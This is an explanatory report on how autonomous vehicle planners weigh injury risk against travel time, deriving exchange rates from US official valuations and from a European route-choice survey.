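# Eliciting Human Valuations of Risk and Time to Set Trade-off Weights for Autonomous Systems

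## What a trade-off weight is and why it needs a human valuation

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, constantly chooses between actions that differ in how long they take and how likely they are to hurt someone. Its planner, the software that decides where to go and how fast, usually compares those actions by adding their expected consequences into a single score. A trade-off weight is the number by which the planner multiplies one kind of consequence, such as minutes of delay or minor injuries, before adding it to the others. Engineers can estimate the delays and probabilities from maps, sensors and crash statistics, but they need human valuations to set the weights, because how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of injury depends on what people care about.

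Take a car with two routes to the same address. The slower route takes 30 minutes. The faster one takes 20, and it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody suffers a minor injury such as a sprained wrist. (The numbers in this example are invented and round.) The planner gives each route a score, and the lower score wins:

score = (weight on delay × expected minutes) + (weight on injury × expected minor injuries)

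"Expected" here means multiplied by probability, so the faster route has 0.0001 more expected injuries than the slower one. Any risk that both routes share does not affect the comparison.

| Weight per minute | Weight per minor injury | Slower route | Faster route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 30 | 20 + 5 = 25 | faster |
| 1 | 200,000 | 30 | 20 + 20 = 40 | slower |
| 10 | 2,000,000 | 300 | 200 + 200 = 400 | slower |

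The bottom row multiplies both weights of the row above by ten. Every score grows tenfold, and the car still takes the slower route. Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice. That ratio is the exchange rate, the amount of delay that counts as much as one minor injury. The car takes the faster route whenever the exchange rate is below 10 ÷ 0.0001 = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours. For this decision, people only need to judge whether a sprained wrist is worse than 1,667 hours of delay.

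Research planners have this structure, with more terms. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that generates many candidate paths for the next few moments, estimates the risk each path poses to every road user, and normally drives the path with the lowest total of its risk, comfort and mobility costs. It repeats this at each time step. Risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) likewise multiplies expected collision severity by a weight that balances it against the car's other costs. The paper remarks that balancing safety against travel efficiency is currently mainly the vehicle designer's job.

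### Leaving the number out

Even a designer who prefers not to say how many hours a minor injury is worth ends up setting a weight for it. Dropping injuries from the score sets their weight to zero, which nobody wants. Forbidding all added risk makes the weight infinite, and then the car barely moves. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that driving at all means accepting some residual risk, and that a planner that allows none runs into what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Any weight between zero and infinity implies an exchange rate between injuries and time, even if nobody has written it down.

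The choice of speed is the clearest example. A 10-kilometre trip takes 15 minutes at 40 km/h and 12 minutes at 50 km/h. If the higher speed adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a minor injury, a designer who knows this and sets the car to 50 has valued the injury at less than 300,000 minutes, or 5,000 hours, while one who sets it to 40 has valued it at more. The same arithmetic applies to following distances and to human traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and rules on safety distances already contain an implicit weighting of acceptable risk against traffic flow.

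Commercial products make such choices without publishing a ratio. The owner's manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a driver-assistance system, lists five speed profiles. The default, Sloth, keeps the car under the speed limit, while Mad Max drives fastest and changes lanes often. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced that the robotaxi company was opening freeway trips to public riders in three regions. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that Waymo's cars would take the freeway when that route is "meaningfully faster", which the software has to define as a number of minutes. Waymo has also made its cars more assertive in city traffic. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), the company's product director, Chris Ludwick, explained that robotaxis that drive too passively can disrupt the flow of traffic,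 so some of the delay falls on other road users.

Each of these choices gives only an upper or a lower bound on the exchange rate, and only if the chooser believed that the faster option was riskier. If Waymo's engineers think freeways are as safe as city streets, their routing rule trades away no safety.

Some implicit exchange rates are harder to spot than a speed setting. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately decline to judge whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury. But their harm scale uses the probability of an injury that is serious or worse, which in effect treats the two outcomes as equal. Two collisions with the same probability of such an injury get the same harm value even if one is much more likely to kill. Their formula for overall risk also divides the summed risks by the number of road users present, as does the formula in Tolksdorf and colleagues. Geisslinger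 and colleagues do this to keep the term on the same scale in quiet and busy scenes. But if the penalty for delay stays the same, an identical added risk to one cyclist weighs a fifth as much with ten road users in view as with two. That may be harmless in practice, but probably no one would have chosen to value a cyclist's safety this way.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues more generally that building machines to optimise a fixed objective will become untenable in real-world applications, because people find it so hard to specify objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. For a car, this could mean using a range of exchange rates instead of one, though somebody would still have to learn the range from people.

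### Ways of asking and watching

Evidence about what people would accept comes from what they do and what they say. A revealed preference is a valuation inferred from choices with real consequences. For example, a commuter who pays a $4 toll to save 15 minutes values that time at $16 an hour or more. A stated preference is a valuation inferred from answers about a hypothetical case, such as a survey question asking the same commuter whether they would pay $4 if such a road existed. The Bureau of Land Management's *Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference Methods*, which reproduces instructions from the White House budget office, treats the hypothetical question as the distinguishing feature of the survey approach.

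The budget office's guidance, reprinted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), classes reductions in health and safety risk as goods that people trade only indirectly, through the prices of related things. Under the guidance, analysts should value these reductions from actual market behaviour where they can, and may consider surveys where practical obstacles rule that out. The obstacles are considerable with autonomous vehicles, because robotaxi apps don't let riders choose between rides with different injury probabilities.

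Both kinds of evidence usually produce an amount of money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for an improvement. For example, a passenger might pay up to $2 extra to avoid the 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury on the faster route. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for something worse. The same passenger might need a $6 discount to accept that chance of injury. The value of time is what a traveller would pay to save an hour of travel, which is at least $16 for the commuter at the toll road.

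Division turns these amounts into an exchange rate between injuries and time. Paying $2 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury implies a value of $20,000 per injury. At $16 an hour, that equals 1,250 hours, which is below the break-even point of 1,667 hours, so the car takes the faster route. The $6 discount implies $60,000 per injury, or 3,750 hours, so the car takes the slower route. The car's route therefore depends on which question the researcher asked, even though the passenger, the risk and the ten minutes are the same.

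Official practice does not dwell on the difference between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analyses, names willingness to pay as the preferred measure of benefits and says in a footnote that the phrase covers both. In economic theory, the right measure depends on who initially holds the entitlement. A passenger shopping for a safer ride is buying safety, so willingness to pay fits. A pedestrian at the kerb already has whatever safety the street offers, has not agreed to sell any of it, and gains nothing from the passenger's ten minutes. Willingness to accept seems to fit the pedestrian better, and it may well give a higher figure.

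### Small risks and identified people

For deaths, the standard quantity is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation defines it as the additional cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If each of 50,000 people would pay $200 to remove a 1 in 50,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. (The department's current figure, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million.)

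Each person in that group has said what a very small change in their own risk is worth to them, and the $10 million appears only when an analyst adds up the payments. None of them has offered to die for that sum. In earlier guidance, the US Department of Transportation insists that it is valuing "reductions in risks" and acknowledges that the conventional name has often caused misunderstanding. Mathematically, the figure is a slope, in dollars per unit of probability, measured where the probability is tiny. Extending it to a probability of one makes no sense, because a person facing certain death might pay everything they own to escape it and might not accept it for any sum.

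The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of a statistical life" in 1968. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, credits him with the crucial step of considering risk instead of individual lives. Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of pricing a life, but Banzhaf judges from later policy debates that the step made them worse. Part of the trouble is that there is no sharp line between statistical and identified lives. A routing decision made before departure spreads a minute risk over unidentified strangers, but by half a second before a likely impact, the risk is concentrated on one visible person. Valuations of small risks apply reasonably well to the routing decision but offer very little guidance about the impact.

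A planner can allow for this by changing its rule as the danger grows. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has a maximum acceptable risk. While some path stays under that limit, the car adds up risk, comfort and mobility. When no path does, it minimises risk alone until one is available again. The exchange rate therefore applies in ordinary driving but not in an emergency. That seems right, although someone still has to choose the limit.

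### What a sum assumes

Adding weighted outcomes is standard well outside robotics. *Regional Air Mobility Flight Demand Modeling in Tennessee State* (2024) builds a generalised cost of travel from quantities that include trip time, the local hourly wage, fatalities per mile and the value of a statistical life. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of traffic restrictions and 20 mph limits in London, multiplies the change in casualties of each severity by an official value per casualty and compares the total with the cost of delay, valued at £20 an hour. The delay of two minutes per vehicle on the surrounding roads is an assumption described in the study as having "no empirical basis in this paper", so the analysis tests values from half a minute to four minutes. This eightfold range changes the cost of delay as much as an eightfold range in the value of time would, so a well-founded weight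 does not help much if the quantity it multiplies is a guess.

Even with good quantities, a plain sum takes for granted that harm counts in proportion to its probability: halve the chance of an injury and its cost halves. This is a choice, and engineers have alternatives. A planner can score a route by its worst case. It can use value at risk, the level of harm that outcomes stay within in, say, 99.9% of cases. Or it can use conditional value at risk, the average harm in the remaining 0.1%. For the faster route, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of one injury, the four measures give:

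| Measure of harm | Injuries counted | Cost at 50,000 minutes per injury | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.0001 | 5 minutes | faster |
| Value at risk (99.9%) | 0 | 0 minutes | faster |
| Conditional value at risk (99.9%) | 0.1 | 5,000 minutes | slower |
| Worst case | 1 | 50,000 minutes | slower |

The exchange rate is the same in every row. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same sensitivity for a car choosing a path near a pedestrian. The ranking of paths changes with the risk measure and with the level of risk the designer will tolerate, and no path is best under all of them. So a valuation from a survey fits a planner only if the survey and the planner treat probability in the same way. Expected value can equate a likely scrape with an unlikely death, so Geisslinger and colleagues add a separate term for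 the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability.

A sum also assumes that the value of a minute does not depend on the level of risk. Ten minutes saved count the same on a quiet road as on an icy one, but people may value them differently. A minute spent frightened is probably worse than a minute spent bored, and travellers mind walking and waiting more than sitting in a vehicle. A sum can account for walking and waiting by giving each kind of minute its own weight, but if the value of a minute changes continuously with the danger, the formula needs a term that multiplies time and risk. Official analysis has much the same limitation. EPA would ideally count interactions between effects, but the models and data are rarely good enough, so the usual practice is to value each effect separately and add the values.

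A trade-off weight in a planner starts with people's answers or choices. These might show, for instance, that the highest chance of a minor injury people will accept to save five minutes is 1 in 10,000. A statistical model turns many such responses into an estimate, here 50,000 minutes per injury. An engineer converts the estimate into weights in the planner's units for harm and progress, and the car uses them to decide whether to take a faster route. An error at any step affects how the car drives. An auditor can also work backwards from the car's behaviour to find what value its designers, knowingly or not, placed on avoiding an injury.

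## From official values to an exchange rate between injury risk and minutes

An engineer without survey data can build an exchange rate between injury risk and time from figures the US government publishes. The Department of Transportation sets dollar values for a statistical life and an hour of travel, and it values each grade of injury as a fraction of a statistical life. Dividing an injury's value by an hour's value gives the rate in hours per injury.

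The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death. The current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, comes from the same method, which the department adopted in 2013. The first column of figures below combines these numbers with an illustrative $20 an hour. The last column uses the official value of an hour, $21.80, from the department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants. That value is in 2024 dollars, so the slides pair it with the 2024 value of a statistical life, $13.7 million.

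| Step | Illustrative | Current official pair |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $14,200,000 | $13,700,000 |
| One minor injury (× 0.003) | $42,600 | $41,100 |
| Value of an hour | $20 | $21.80 |
| One minor injury in time | 2,130 hours | 1,885 hours |
| 1% chance of a minor injury | $426, or 21.3 hours | $411, or 18.9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 chance | $4.26, or 12.8 minutes | $4.11, or 11.3 minutes |
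| One-in-a-million chance | 4 cents, or 7.7 seconds | 4 cents, or 6.8 seconds |

In the earlier two-route example, the faster route saved ten minutes and added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury. At official values, that chance is equivalent to losing 11.3 minutes, slightly more than the ten saved, so the car takes the slower route.

The $21.80 is probably an average over personal and business trips, although Caltrans, California's transport department, lists it as the federal value for personal travel. Caltrans also lists $28.20 an hour for personal trips between cities. Federal rules value time on those trips at 70% of hourly household income and time on local personal trips at 50%, so an hour of local personal travel is worth about $20.10 and a minor injury is equivalent to about 2,040 hours.

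### Hours per statistical life

The division by the value of time is the same for every injury, so it only needs doing once. Hours per statistical life is the value of a statistical life divided by the value of time. The official pair gives $13,700,000 ÷ $21.80, or about 628,000 hours. (That is 72 years, close to a human lifespan, but only by coincidence.) The delay that balances any risk is then:

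delay = probability × severity fraction × hours per statistical life

| Injury grade | Fraction of a death | Hours per injury | Delay for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 1,885 | 7 seconds |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 29,500 | 1 min 46 s |
| Serious | 0.105 | 66,000 | 3 min 58 s |
| Severe | 0.266 | 167,200 | 10 min |
| Critical | 0.593 | 372,700 | 22 min |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | 628,400 | 38 min |

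The unit doesn't depend on currency or price level, so it is useful for comparing studies from different countries and decades, such as the European surveys of route choice. The ratio also changes slowly. White (2016), in *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, valued an hour of local personal travel at $13.60 in 2015 dollars. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) uses $19.40 in 2023 dollars. The value of a statistical life rose from $9.6 million to $13.2 million over the same years, so hours per statistical life on local personal trips fell only from 706,000 to 680,000. The department assumes that both values grow in proportion to income, so most of the growth cancels in the ratio.

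### Where the fractions come from

The grades come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). The federal guidance uses a version called the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades people by their worst injury, so analysts apply one fraction to each injured person, regardless of how many injuries they have.

The U.S. Department of Transportation writes that the fractions should, in principle, reflect what potential victims would pay to avoid each grade of injury. Because such estimates generally exist only for an average injury that causes someone to miss a day of work, the department took its fractions from a study by Rebecca Spicer and Ted Miller that uses quality-adjusted life years. This measure counts a year of poor health as part of a year of full health. A fraction of 0.003 means that the average minor injury takes away 0.3% of the victim's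 remaining healthy life, with future years discounted at 4% a year.

So the fractions are judgments of lost health, made without asking anyone to choose between a minor injury and a delay. Using them in a planner assumes that people would pay 0.3% as much to avoid a small chance of a minor injury as to avoid the same chance of death. They might pay more, because they dread pain next week more than its share of a lifetime warrants, or less, because they care little about injuries that heal.

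The resulting exchange rate looks high, since 1,885 hours is almost eleven months of full-time work and few people would give that up to avoid a sprained wrist. It looks high partly because the rate, like the value of a statistical life, only applies to small risks. The department warns that willingness to pay stops rising in proportion to risk when the payment becomes a substantial part of annual income, and the $41,100 for a certain minor injury is about half of a typical household's annual income. The $411 for a 1% chance is a much smaller part of that income, but 19 hours still seems like a long delay to accept to avoid a 1% chance of a sprain.

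Averaging probably explains some of the rest, because grade 1 can include both a bruise that fades in a week and a neck strain that hurts for months. For someone with 40 years left to live, 0.3% is about 44 days of full health before discounting, which fits the neck strain much better than the bruise. A planner that applies 0.003 to every predicted scrape is likely to be too cautious about them.

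### Which injuries count as minor

Crash records rarely use the medical scale. Police officers grade injuries at the scene on the KABCO scale, which runs from K (killed) through A, B and C to O (no injury). Grade B is an evident injury that is neither serious nor fatal. Caltrans calls it "suspected minor injury" in its book of 2024 crash data, and federal tables list it as "non-incapacitating". Grade C, "possible injury", covers people who report pain but have no visible injury.

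An engineer who looks up the value of a minor injury could therefore find any of three numbers. The table gives them per injured person in 2023 dollars, with time valued at that year's rate of $21.10 an hour.

| Meaning of "minor" | Value per person | Hours per injury | Delay for a 1 in 100,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical grade 1 | $39,600 | 1,877 | 1.1 minutes |
| Police grade C, possible injury | $118,000 | 5,592 | 3.4 minutes |
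| Police grade B, suspected minor injury | $246,900 | 11,701 | 7.0 minutes |

The definition can change how the car drives. In the earlier speed example, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saved three minutes and added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a minor injury. The car should drive at 50 under the medical definition and at 40 under either police definition.

The police grades have higher dollar values than the medical grades because officers estimate how badly someone is hurt before a doctor has seen them. The U.S. Department of Transportation converts each police grade into a mix of medical grades, using probabilities from the federal road safety agency. A few worse injuries raise the average a lot, because a moderate injury is valued at almost 16 times as much as a minor one. If one in ten supposedly minor injuries turned out to be moderate, the average value would be about two and a half times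 as high. The department assigns $5,300 even to a person the officer records as unhurt.

State tables often give the cost of a crash instead of the cost of an injured person, which adds a further complication. MassDOT, the Massachusetts transport department, puts a suspected-minor-injury crash at $354,100 and a possible-injury crash at $208,000, in 2024 dollars. Those totals include economic costs of about $90,500 and $66,800, as well as lost quality of life. In the federal figures, the cost is $229,800 for a person with an injury of unknown severity, but it rises to $329,500 for an injury crash because the average injury crash hurts 1.43 people.

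A planner that predicts only the chance of a collision needs the cost per crash. If it predicts the number of people hurt, it needs the cost per person instead, because the cost per crash would overcount the harm. Crash costs may also differ between states. FHWA's *Crash Costs for Highway Safety Analysis* (2022), a federal highway guide, found no nationally recommended set, so each state chose its own sources and updates. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, starts from the guide's costs per injured person in 2010 dollars and adjusts them for prices and local conditions.

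### How firm the official values are

The U.S. Department of Transportation bases its value of a statistical life on wages. In the 1960s and 1970s, US analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings, and later switched to willingness to pay for safety. In 2013, on the advice of five economists, the Department decided to use only studies of the extra pay that workers receive for riskier jobs, and only those that drew on a full census of workplace deaths. It found 15 such studies and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The previous method, which relied on reviews of older research, had given $5.8 million for 2007. Consumer prices rose only about a tenth between those years, so inflation explains little of the increase.

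The average depended heavily on which studies the department included. The department dropped two estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. W. Kip Viscusi, one of the five advisers, had written or co-written six of the nine remaining studies. The department also left out a study of professional drivers because it covered only that occupation.

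The value of time is closer to a convention. White values an hour of local personal travel at half of hourly median household income, a proportion unchanged since 1997, and gives 35% to 60% as a plausible range. White doubles the value for time spent walking or waiting, and acknowledges that neither the research nor the judgments of expert panels agree closely enough "to eliminate arbitrariness".

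For the value of a statistical life, the department asks analysts to test $5.4 million and $13.4 million as well as the central $9.6 million, all in 2015 dollars. Combined with White's range for the value of time, these figures make a minor injury equivalent to between about 990 and 4,220 hours. The break-even point in the two-route example, 1,667 hours, falls inside that range, so the official figures don't determine which route the car should take.

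An engineer can easily miss this by testing the values in the wrong pairs. MnDOT's *Cost-Effectiveness & Benefit-Cost Analysis for Transportation Projects* (2025), from Minnesota's transport department, calls for a low, a most likely and a high outlook, with all inputs moving together. That makes sense for a road project that saves both time and lives, because raising either value raises the project's benefits. But an exchange rate divides one value by the other, so changes in the same direction partly cancel. Pairing low with low and high with high in the federal ranges gives only 1,700 to 2,460 hours, and the car takes the slower route every time. An engineer testing a planner should pair the low injury value with the high time value, and the high injury value with the low time value.

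### From road projects to single manoeuvres

Officials made these values to judge public projects and regulations. The 2026 slides from the U.S. Department of Transportation use a hypothetical $50 million rail project that includes a bridge to replace a level crossing. The crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. Each year, the time saved is worth $403,155 and the deaths prevented are worth $9.59 million. Department economists then check the assumptions, vary the main inputs and consider benefits they cannot quantify.

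The department's 2016 guidance cautions that its values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions". A planner uses the exchange rate as such a threshold, and no economist reviews its decisions.

Borrowing the values also assumes that seven seconds are worth 1/514 as much as an hour, which is open to doubt. The original 1997 version of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance* mentions the argument that people can put large blocks of time to other uses but can do little with small savings. White notes research suggesting that small savings may have negligible benefits, but keeps the value per minute constant, partly because the time changes from any government action consist of many smaller ones. That reasoning works fairly well for a vehicle too. Thirty delays of seven seconds add three and a half minutes to a trip, which a passenger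 would notice. This justifies a constant weight as a rule for the whole trip, even if nobody would pay to avoid a single delay.

Official time values are also per person. The crossing example multiplies by 1.52, the average number of people in a car. If a planner counts actual passengers instead, the weight on delay doubles when a second one gets in, and the planner allows twice as much risk to a cyclist to save the same few seconds. For an empty robotaxi, only delay to the traffic behind it would count. Using the average for every trip avoids these effects but misstates the passengers' combined delay on most trips.

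The largest errors may come from the probabilities. Applicants for federal grants typically estimate crash risk from three to seven years of records for the road. A car has to predict the risk of a single manoeuvre within a fraction of a second, and a handful of similar events is too few to check a one-in-a-million prediction. If the car predicts a one-in-a-million chance of a minor injury and the true chance is one in 100,000, the delay worth accepting is 68 seconds instead of 7. That tenfold error is larger than the official range for the exchange rate.

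## Route-choice surveys that price time and crash risk together

The official exchange rate combines a value of life and a value of time from separate sources, so no group of people weighed one against the other. A stated choice experiment puts both in the same question. Respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in cost, time, risk or other attributes, and a statistical model estimates from their choices how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

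Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022), in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, ran such an experiment in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Their 8,002 respondents had all driven on a motorway in the past year. Each imagined driving 50 km on a motorway, alone and at their own expense, and chose between two routes eight times. One of the pairs looked like this:

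| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the trip | €10 | €5.50 |
| Travel time | 52 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Car drivers killed per year | 1 | 22 |
| Car drivers seriously injured per year | 3 | 93 |

Respondents also read that each route carries 20 million vehicles a year, so one death a year means a 1 in 20 million chance of death per trip. A driver who picks route A spends €4.50 and 24 minutes to avoid the higher risk on route B. A serious injury is grade 3 or worse on the medical scale. The survey described such injuries as needing hospital treatment, affecting daily life for a short or long time, and sometimes threatening life. The instructions stressed that the danger came from other drivers, so that people would not assume they could avoid it by driving carefully.

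### Choosing which pairs to show

Each attribute had four evenly spaced levels.

| Attribute | Levels | Assumed value of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €5.50, €7, €8.50, €10 | €1.50 |
| Time (minutes) | 28, 36, 44, 52 | €1.53 |
| Deaths per year | 1, 8, 15, 22 | €1.60 |
| Serious injuries per year | 3, 48, 93, 138 | €1.55 |

These levels make 256 possible routes and more than 32,000 pairs, most of which would not be worth asking about. If one route is so much better that everyone picks it, the answers don't help estimate the exchange rate. An efficient design is a small set of pairs chosen to estimate the model's coefficients as precisely as possible. Schoeters and colleagues used a D-efficient design, in which software searches for the set with the lowest D-error, a measure of the combined uncertainty in all the coefficients.

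How informative a pair is depends on the preferences the survey is trying to measure, so designers start from guesses, called priors. Schoeters and colleagues took theirs from earlier research: €4.586 million per statistical life, €688,000 per serious injury and €11.50 an hour. Their Bayesian design allows for error in the priors by averaging over a range of values. The search produced 14 pairs in two blocks of seven. Each respondent saw one block, plus a check question in which one route was plainly worse.

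The same guesses determined the spacing of the levels. One step up in any attribute was supposed to be about as bad as one step up in any other, so that people would have a reason to consider all four. The two routes differ on every attribute in all 14 pairs. This makes the choices informative but hard, and probably pushes some respondents towards a shortcut such as always taking the cheapest route.

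### From answers to valuations

The model behind the analysis is the random utility model. It assumes that people choose the option with the higher utility, where utility is a part that depends on the attributes plus a random part that the researcher cannot observe. With the survey's average coefficients, the part that depends on the attributes is:

V = −0.240 × euros − 0.065 × minutes − 0.074 × deaths − 0.011 × serious injuries

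All the signs are negative because people dislike all four. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing route A has a simple form, the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

For the pair above, V is −5.89 for route A and −5.79 for route B, so the formula gives route A a probability of 48%. The pair is a good question because this is close to an even split. To estimate the coefficients, software searches for the values that make the whole set of observed answers most probable.

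A single coefficient means little by itself because its size depends on how random the answers are. As a test, Schoeters and colleagues dropped 1,137 people whose choices were inconsistent. All four coefficients grew by around 70% because the remaining answers were less random. The value of time barely changed, from €16.1 to €15.9 an hour, because it is a ratio of two coefficients, so the effect of randomness cancels out.

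| Valuation | Calculation | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time | 60 × 0.065 ÷ 0.240 | €16.1 an hour |
| Value of a statistical life | 20 million × 0.074 ÷ 0.240 | €6.19 million |
| Value of a serious injury | 20 million × 0.011 ÷ 0.240 | €950,000 |

(The calculations give slightly different answers from the published values, partly because the coefficients here have only two or three digits.)

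A planner can divide risk by time without converting either to money. One extra death per 20 million trips is as bad as 0.074 ÷ 0.065 = 1.14 minutes of delay, and one extra serious injury is as bad as about 10 seconds. Multiplying 1.14 minutes by 20 million trips gives about 379,000 hours per statistical life. The more precise published values give €6.19 million ÷ €16.1, or about 384,000 hours. A serious injury comes to about 59,000 hours.

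On these figures, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death justifies a delay of 23 minutes, compared with 38 minutes at official US values. Avoiding the same chance of a serious injury justifies a delay of about three and a half minutes. The US figure for a grade 3 injury alone is nearly four minutes, even though the European category also includes worse injuries.

Expressing the value of a statistical life in hours instead of euros also changes how the countries compare. German respondents valued a statistical life at €7.35 million and French respondents at €5.35 million, but the French also put the lowest value on their time, €12.9 an hour against €19.0 in Germany. In hours, France has the highest value at 415,000, followed by Germany at 387,000, the Netherlands at 384,000 and Belgium at 345,000. The lower French value in euros therefore does not necessarily mean less concern for safety.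 Schoeters and colleagues suggest that French drivers may pay more attention to cost because they are used to toll roads. If so, that would distort the amounts in euros but not the rate at which drivers trade time for safety.

The survey did not include minor injuries, so an engineer who needs a weight for them has to borrow a fraction from elsewhere. The official US fraction of 0.003 would give about 1,150 hours per minor injury. That is below the break-even point of 1,667 hours in the two-route example, so the car would take the faster route instead of the slower one it took under the official values.

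### What mixed logit adds

The simple logit model assumes everyone has the same preferences and treats seven answers from one person as if they came from seven different people. Mixed logit drops both assumptions. It gives each person their own coefficients, drawn from a distribution, and keeps them the same from one question to the next. The software estimates the distribution by drawing many possible sets of coefficients, calculating the probability of the answers under each, and averaging.

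In Schoeters and colleagues' study, mixed logit fitted the answers much better but changed the averages only slightly. The value of a statistical life fell from €6.29 million to €6.19 million, and the value of time fell from €17.0 to €16.1 an hour. The main benefit of mixed logit is that it estimates how much people differ, with individual values of a statistical life ranging from €3.2 million to €9.0 million.

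That picture depends on the shape of the distribution, which the researcher chooses. Schoeters and colleagues used a normal distribution for the value of time. It has no lower limit, and some individual values were as low as −€6.8 an hour, which taken literally means those drivers would pay to spend longer in the car. For risk, they used a triangular distribution from zero to twice the average. This excludes people who like danger, but also anyone who cares more than twice as much about a death as the average respondent. The model therefore can't show an engineer who wants to protect unusually cautious people how strong their concern can be.

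### People who would not trade

Some answers don't fit a model of trade-offs. Schoeters and colleagues removed 445 people who chose the plainly worse route in a check question. The check catches only some careless respondents, since someone who clicks at random passes half the time.

A larger group, 2,513 of the remaining 7,557, always chose the route that was best on a single attribute, a pattern called lexicographic choice. Of these, 991 always took the fastest route, 705 the one with the fewest deaths, 548 the cheapest and 269 the one with the fewest serious injuries.

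People who always picked the route with fewer deaths, or always picked the fastest, may still be willing to trade. Fairly ordinary preferences can produce the same answers, because the survey offered no choice extreme enough to make these people switch. For example, a driver who has average views on cost, time and serious injuries and never makes a mistake will pick the route with fewer deaths in all seven pairs of one block if they value a statistical life at more than about €12 million, roughly double the average. In the other block, the threshold is about €14 million. Someone who always picks the fastest route may simply value an hour at €29 in one block or €45 in the other.

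Schoeters and colleagues therefore asked all 2,513 for their reasons.

- 370 said they had simplified the task, and the researchers removed them.
- 1,203 agreed that they would always take, for example, the safest route, even if the cost or travel time were very high. The researchers counted this as refusing to trade and removed them too.
- 768 said they had a strong preference for one attribute, and the researchers checked this against separate questions that asked directly about willingness to pay.

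The check was strict about time. Of the 343 people who claimed a strong preference for the fastest route, 244 gave a value of time below the average of people who had traded, so the researchers dropped them. They dropped 59 of the 178 who claimed a strong preference for fewer deaths. In all, they removed 2,030 people and kept 483, which left 5,527 for the analysis. (The reasons in the paper account for 1,876 of the 2,030.)

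As a test, the researchers put the 2,030 back.

| | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | €6.19 million | €6.35 million |
| Value of a serious injury | €950,000 | €810,000 |
| Value of time | €16.1 an hour | €16.9 an hour |
| Hours per statistical life | 384,000 | 376,000 |
| Hours per serious injury | 59,000 | 48,000 |

The exchange rate falls by 2% for deaths but by nearly a fifth for serious injuries, so Schoeters and colleagues' description of the differences as limited is fair only for deaths. This is probably because people who always took the fastest route and people who always avoided deaths roughly cancel out, while few people paid attention only to serious injuries.

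Whether the 1,203 respondents should count is still an open question, even though the average is stable. A weighted sum can't represent someone who would accept any delay for a safer route. Few of the 1,203 can mean this literally, since they all drive on motorways. But some may hold a view that a planner should take into account in another way, such as by setting a limit on acceptable risk. Researchers who remove them from the sample are assuming that adding up weighted outcomes is the right way to choose.

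### Risks higher than any real road

Only the lowest risk levels in the survey were realistic. They were one death and three serious injuries a year, the averages for 50 km of motorway in the four countries. The highest levels had 22 times as many deaths and 46 times as many serious injuries. Schoeters and colleagues exaggerated the risk deliberately because real motorways differ too little in risk to make people weigh it against other factors, and they thought most drivers don't know the true numbers. About a third of the final sample found parts of the scenarios unrealistic. Excluding those people raised the value of a statistical life slightly, to €6.40 million.

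The two routes in every pair differed by at least seven deaths a year, seven times the total on a typical road. No respondent therefore had to decide whether avoiding a single death per 20 million trips was worth a minute. The figure of 1.14 minutes assumes that avoiding one death is worth exactly a seventh as much as avoiding seven. The paper notes that studies of smaller risk reductions tend to find higher values per life, a sign of scope insensitivity, the tendency to value reductions of very different sizes nearly the same.

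There is a more worrying possibility. Multiplying each coefficient by the size of one step in the design gives:

| One step | Loss of utility |
|---|---|
| €1.50 | 0.36 |
| 8 minutes | 0.52 |
| 7 deaths | 0.52 |
| 45 serious injuries | 0.50 |

On average, respondents treated one step of time, one step of deaths and one step of serious injuries as almost equally bad. If they had ignored the numbers and noticed only how many steps apart the routes were, one 8-minute step would have counted as much as one step of 7 deaths, or 381,000 hours per statistical life. The estimate from the survey was 384,000 hours. For serious injuries, both figures are about 59,000 hours.

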